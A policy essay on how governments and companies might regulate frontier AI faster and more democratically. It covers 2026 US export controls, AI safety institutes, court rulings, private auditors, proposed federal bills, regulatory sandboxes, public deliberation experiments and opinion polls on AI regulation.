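The administration gives a different account of the Anthropic case. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in handling security concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). If so, officials were reacting to a particular danger, and the case does not prove that they would punish a company merely for declining a review. Still, any developer thinking of declining has seen a competitor lose its main products overnight.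 OpenAI complied but said this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

Outsiders cannot check how the review has worked since then. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that they had not published it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered. Large companies had seen it, but open-source developers mostly had to guess what it said, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. Companies can read the rules that legislators write, even when those rules are bad.

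The Commerce Department acted in ten days because Congress had long ago given it power over exports. Its restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* concludes that officials can undo executive measures as easily as they make them, and that only legislation would also bind the next administration.

### Expert agencies

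In November 2023 Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute, whose specialists test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Parliament has never given the institute the power to demand a model from a company or delay a release, so companies choose whether to cooperate. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the big developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, although several had promised to. By the end of that year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given it access before release. The institute's influence comes from expertise that companies find useful and from the embarrassment of refusing.

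The Biden administration set up the American counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and American competitiveness. Trump's June 2026 order does not mention CAISI and gives the decisive judgement to the NSA. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions from Axios' *AI+ Government* about the omission. CAISI has little independence, because a secretary can redirect it and a president can bypass it.

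Congress could create a stronger agency, but two Supreme Court decisions limit what that agency could do. In one of them, Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the court ended a 40-year-old practice in which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. For example, if Congress told an agency to regulate "dangerous AI models", the agency might apply this to a team of small models working together. Courts would once have given great weight to the agency's view that a team counts as a "model", but now they would decide the question themselves, perhaps years later.

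Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term or set a threshold, and a court will then check mainly whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. So an agency's definition of "covered model" would be more likely to hold up in court if the statute ordered the agency to define the term and review the definition every year than if it left the phrase vague. When a power has great economic or political importance, courts also expect Congress to grant it clearly.

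In June 2026, the Supreme Court sided with Trump in Trump v. Slaughter. He had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission, without the neglect or misconduct that the commission's statute requires for removal. Congress can still give an AI agency money, experts and duties, but it can no longer count on protecting the agency's leaders from a president who dislikes their decisions. The ruling also weakens Marchant's plan for enforcing soft law, which relies on the same commission to pursue companies that break public promises. A president now has more say over whether the commission pursues a company he is friendly to.

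The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require public disclosure whenever an administration restricts a model, to guarantee the company access to a court, and perhaps to give itself a way to override the restriction. The override would be the weakest of these safeguards because, since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, Congress can reverse an executive action only by passing a measure that the president may veto.

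### Private checkers

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a way to keep public control without asking officials to master the technology. The legislature or an agency sets a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve it. Every AI company must hire one of these regulators and obey its rules, but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods of checking, and can change those methods without waiting for a new law. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any whose clients miss the target.

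Supporters like the arrangement because the public goal changes slowly even when the technology changes quickly. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, told Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect, permanent rules "won't work".

But the government has to be able to measure the outcome, as it can by counting car crashes. With frontier models, a careless checker might look as good as a careful one for years, because the government can't count catastrophes that haven't happened.

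A checker also has reason to please whoever pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities issued by the banks that paid them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment supports private checking, but not the part of Hadfield and Clark's design that lets the company choose its checker.

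The temptation would be greater in AI, where an auditor would have very few customers and losing one would cut much of its income. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that no independent market for such checks exists yet. It proposes that the government do the checks first and gradually hand them over to private firms it has approved. Meanwhile, the companies in the September accord are choosing their own auditors.

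### Laws that adjust themselves

Legislators can also write a statute whose requirements change as the technology does. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed this in *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which calls for policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches set levels of ability. A legislature might decide today that any model able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided must pass a security inspection before release. It would debate the rule once, and the duty would begin when a model showed that ability, whether in two months or ten years. It is difficult to choose a test of that ability that will still measure the right thing by then, and to make sure that the developer does not run it alone.

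Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, favours deadlines with default rules. If officials miss the date for writing a regulation, a rule legislators chose in advance applies instead. Congress did something similar in 1984, when it banned companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. The agency issued the last large batch in May 1990, on the day of the final deadline.

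A default works only if legislators are willing to let it take effect, and EU legislators were unwilling when the standards for high-risk AI were late.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three federal proposals from late 2026 that use some of these ideas. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

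| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet safety standards that the government sets |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

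Congress can draft quickly. The first version of FRONTIER went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, although the bill has since lost its Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, at least formally. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would give a legal basis to something close to what the Trump administration already does. All three proposals would place the regulator under a cabinet secretary, which avoids a fight over Slaughter but leaves little hope that the regulator would be independent of the president.

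SAFE AI delegates the most authority. It would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. After Loper Bright, such powers are easier to defend in court if the statute spells them out. The proposal also includes civil penalties, and its sponsors promise in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) that it will "adapt as the technology changes".

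The commerce secretary's power to halt a dangerous model by emergency order would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would wait 18 months. Hashim calls that "a very, very long wait", and at METR's latest rate the time horizon of AI agents would grow about 32-fold in the meantime. CAISI would need time to hire evaluators and write standards before it could inspect anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly says that any review before release is effective only if the agency has the staff to keep up with every new model. Until the other provisions took effect, though, the secretary would hold a power much like the one the administration used in June, with few standards to guide it. A default rule could narrow that gap, for instance by making each company's published safety plan enforceable from the first day until CAISI replaced it.

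Any of the three bills that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. If SAFE AI then took 11 months to become law, as the Take It Down Act did, it would be enacted in December 2027, and most of its duties would begin in mid-2029.

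## Trials of faster methods, and what opinion polls show

### Regulatory sandboxes

Regulators can study a new product before they write general rules for it. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm applies to test a product on real customers under a regulator's supervision. They agree on a plan that limits how many customers take part, how long the test lasts and how much anyone can lose. The regulator may explain how an unclear rule applies, grant a restricted licence or waive a rule during the test. Afterwards the firm reports its results, then seeks a full licence, changes the product or drops it.

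Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known sandbox in 2016 and admitted financial firms in batches, usually for about six months. Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr and colleagues studied it in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*. Because firms entered at different times, the researchers could compare those already inside with similar firms outside. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any capital rose by half. The researchers think investors learned more about these firms and worried less about how regulators would treat them.

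More investment benefits the firms, but it does not show that their customers were safer. Investors might pay more for a firm precisely because a regulator had relaxed a rule for it. To measure protection, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation claims for sandbox products with those for similar products outside the sandbox. The study also did not measure whether the regulator changed its general rules sooner, which is what matters for the pacing problem. A trial with a few hundred bank customers is also a poor model for frontier AI, where the worst dangers are rare and could spread far beyond the people who agreed to the test.

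The EU's AI Act required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the amending law of June 2026 postponed the deadline to 2027. Firms in a sandbox that follow their test plan in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act, though they must still compensate anyone they harm. Spain had already chosen 12 high-risk systems for its sandbox in 2025, and that December it published 16 guides to complying with the Act. The guides are not binding, but companies could work from them while the official standards were late.

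### Public deliberation in Taiwan

Taiwan has the longest record of using online consultation to make rules for technology. In 2014, volunteers and officials set up a process called vTaiwan, using software named Polis. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's, but cannot reply to them, so they have little to gain from picking a fight. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights the statements that several groups support.

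*This Is No Way to Rule a Country*, by Sorota and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gives Taiwan's handling of Uber as an example of AI strengthening democracy. Uber arrived in 2013, vTaiwan held its consultation in 2015, and the government adopted several of the points of agreement in new taxi rules in 2016. The consultation used Polis, which at that time relied on ordinary statistical clustering and counts as AI only in a loose sense. The conflict also continued after the consultation, and Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 in a dispute over fines.

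A later case was much faster. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen numbers to ask about fraudulent online adverts, many of which used faked images of celebrities. It picked 447 volunteers who roughly matched the population, and they discussed remedies online in small groups. In July the legislature passed a law that made platforms verify who was paying for adverts. Tang has since said that adverts impersonating celebrities fell by more than 90%, though the fall may be due more to the law's penalties than to the way people chose them.

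Tang argues that elections carry too little information, because each voter supplies only a few bits every four years, and that frequent online deliberation would let governments respond sooner. The fraud law partly supports this, since Taiwan's legislature acted within four months of the discussion even though no party held a majority in 2024. But hardly anyone defends fraudulent adverts, just as hardly anyone in Congress opposed the Take It Down Act. Deliberation would face a harder test on a question like whether to halt a profitable model.

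### Consultations run by AI companies

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, also used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting "constitution" and compared it with one trained on the company's own. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in tests and did about as well at language and mathematics. The two constitutions shared half of their ideas.

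Anthropic later borrowed a principle on disability from the exercise but kept control of the drafting. In January 2026 it published a new constitution, written by a small internal team with help from the model and some outside experts, according to Landemore, as quoted by Gardels. The company has also used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. This was very fast, but the users never heard one another's arguments, so it was closer to a survey than a deliberation.

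OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to build ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it "never amounted to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support". In 2025 OpenAI did change parts of its published rules for model behaviour after asking about 1,000 people around the world to judge sample answers. Meta held a larger forum with Stanford University in 2022, at which nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries met in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Meta then held two forums on generative AI, each with more than 1,000 people.

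California's Office of Data and Innovation runs an online platform called Engaged California. The state first used it to consult survivors of the 2025 Los Angeles fires and has since turned to the effects of AI on work.

| Trial | Time taken | Who chose the question | Did the result bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan on Uber | About a year from consultation to rules | Volunteers and officials | No, but the government adopted several points |
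| Taiwan on fraudulent adverts | Four months from discussion to law | The digital ministry | No, but the legislature then passed a law |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Less than a year | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No |
| OpenAI's ten pilots | About eight months | OpenAI set the theme and the teams chose the details | No |
| Meta's 2022 forum | About six months from discussion to published results | Meta, with Stanford | No |
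| Engaged California on AI | Under way in 2026 | The state government | No |

No company had to follow a trial's conclusions until a government adopted them as rules. Participants in Taiwan knew that ministers and legislators might act on what they agreed, while those in the companies' trials could only hope that the sponsor would listen.

### Landemore's three tiers

Landemore's 2026 plan would turn these experiments into a worldwide process with three tiers. In the first tier, chatbots would ask people what they want AI to do and what it must never do, and the organisers would publish an interim draft within months. They would break the results down by region so that a global average did not hide disagreements. In the second tier, people would discuss the draft online, with AI systems moderating. In the third, citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums in each country would feed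 into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

The later tiers are meant partly to correct the AI models. Landemore cites The Economist's comparison of 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries. Some models gave more secular or individualist answers than any society in the survey, so a model summarising the world's opinions might skew the summary towards its own answers.

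One objection is that companies would be running a consultation on their own regulation. They would write the questions, own the models that summarised the answers and decide how to respond to an unwelcome result. A company could ask how politely a chatbot should refuse a request without ever asking whether the chatbot should be on sale. Landemore wants an independent record of the process, which would expose tampering with the answers but would not stop a company from asking the wrong question. An outside body with authority over the questions would be a better safeguard, but companies would have to agree to it or legislators would have to impose it.

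The plan also still faces a trade-off between speed and legitimacy. Companies have the most control over the draft that could appear within months, while the assemblies would take years, perhaps as long as the EU needed for its AI Act. Landemore expects the slower tiers to take over before the first draft becomes hard to change, but stopgaps sometimes last, as President Biden's computing threshold did.

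### AI as an aid to lawmaking

Software might help people agree sooner. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), with more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a public question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the broadest predicted support, collected criticisms and revised the statement.

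Participants preferred the AI's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. In the main comparison, however, the human mediators were other participants with no professional training. Group members exchanged written opinions only through the mediator, never face to face. The experiment measured whether people endorsed a statement, not whether opposing parties would vote for a law and accept it afterwards.

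Faster methods also need people who are willing to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found in a survey experiment with 1,850 Germans that people were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. A faster process that puts off people who distrust AI would leave out many of those with the most reason to object.

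The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue more broadly that AI can help legislators with few staff to draft detailed bills, find conflicts with existing law and summarise thousands of public comments. Detailed statutes leave agencies less to interpret, an advantage that has grown in America since the Loper Bright ruling. One of their examples is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where in 2023 the city council unanimously passed a measure on stolen water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it.

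That story is also a warning, because 35 councillors voted for a text and only its sponsor knew where it came from. In *Rethinking Democracy for the Age of AI*, Schneier (2023) wanted government to become more agile but feared that AI would help the rich find loopholes and write "micro-legislation", small clauses that quietly benefit one person or firm. He thought AI could also help others catch such clauses before they became law. He insisted that any system acting for a citizen should be controlled by that citizen, and worried that people who left the work to machines would forget how to run a democracy.

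Public consultations can be flooded with fake comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to the federal communications regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. This was before chatbots could easily word each comment differently. An agency that used AI to summarise such comments would get a summary quickly, but it would misrepresent public opinion.

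Disagreement delays bills on frontier AI far more than drafting does, though better tools might shorten delays caused by legislators not understanding the subject.

### What people tell pollsters

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% wanted more in October, up six points since the previous December, and only 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive project, but 61% of Republicans also wanted more regulation. Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, reported a similar majority from a University of Southern California survey.

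Many of the more specific questions come from groups with a position to promote. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger rules, questioned 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June. It made them choose between policies and showed them the strongest objection to each. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative. This design is better than asking whether people like safety, but people who join online panels may differ from those who do not.

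Pollsters have asked whether government is too slow much less often than whether people want rules. They usually ask about the speed of the technology. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, in a survey of 2,140 people that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC ran from 24 to 28 September. Unlike the AI Policy Institute, NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. The news outlet Transformer ran its own poll on the 2028 presidential race and published it in December alongside an essay by the FRONTIER Act's sponsor. Its headline result was that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Both results concern how fast companies should go, so someone who agrees with either could still want Congress to take its time.

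Other polls have asked questions closer to the speed of government. In May, Fox News asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40% said extremely urgent and 37% said very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). In October, most voters told Reuters and Ipsos that the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough (Political Wire, 2026, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*). These voters wanted action, but they may have blamed politicians' priorities rather than the pace of the legislative process.

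Many Americans doubt that the government can regulate AI well. Fox News found early in 2026 that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that had barely changed since 2023 (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). In a poll commissioned in December 2025 by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 36% trusted the Trump administration a great deal or a fair amount to regulate AI "in a way that protects the public", while 39% did not trust it at all (Tech Oversight, 2026). In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

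Part of this distrust depends on who is in office. Between 17 and 23 February, the Pew Research Center asked adults how confident they were in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively". It found that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans (*In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, 2026). Since Fox's overall figure stayed much the same under Biden and Trump, supporters of the two parties seem to have switched views, while a large group doubted the government under both presidents.

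That distrust does not lead people to prefer the companies. Navigator's respondents trusted independent experts outside government and industry the most. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard and Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The two findings are compatible if people want experts to have public authority without being controlled by politicians, which has become harder to arrange since Trump v. Slaughter. Schmidt and Sorota cite 2025 surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project in which people in several countries believed that chatbots could make better decisions for them than their elected representatives could.

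Most voters do not feel strongly enough about AI or data centres to choose a candidate over them. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report that fewer than 0.5% of voters in an October New York Times and Siena poll named either as their most important issue. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) instead cites exit polls in which voters called AI and data centres a major factor, and more than 40 local ballot measures on data centres, in which voters chose limits in all but one case. An issue can matter to many people without being their top concern, but members of Congress take less risk in postponing a law when few voters would punish them for failing to pass it.

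Some pollsters do ask people about trade-offs. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters in a December 2025 Fox News poll preferred careful development to rapid progress meant to stay ahead of countries like China. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) described a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group that Alex Bores founded. Supporters of both parties said that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future.

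People did not have to choose between quick rules and democratic control over them in any of these polls. Gallup and Fox asked people to weigh safety against the speed of the technology, and the alternative in the Bores poll was unpopular and offered no gain in time. A pollster could ask whether people would rather have a rule from an agency in three months, which Congress could not easily reverse, or a rule from Congress in two years. Until someone does, neither side of the argument about speed can claim that the public agrees with it.
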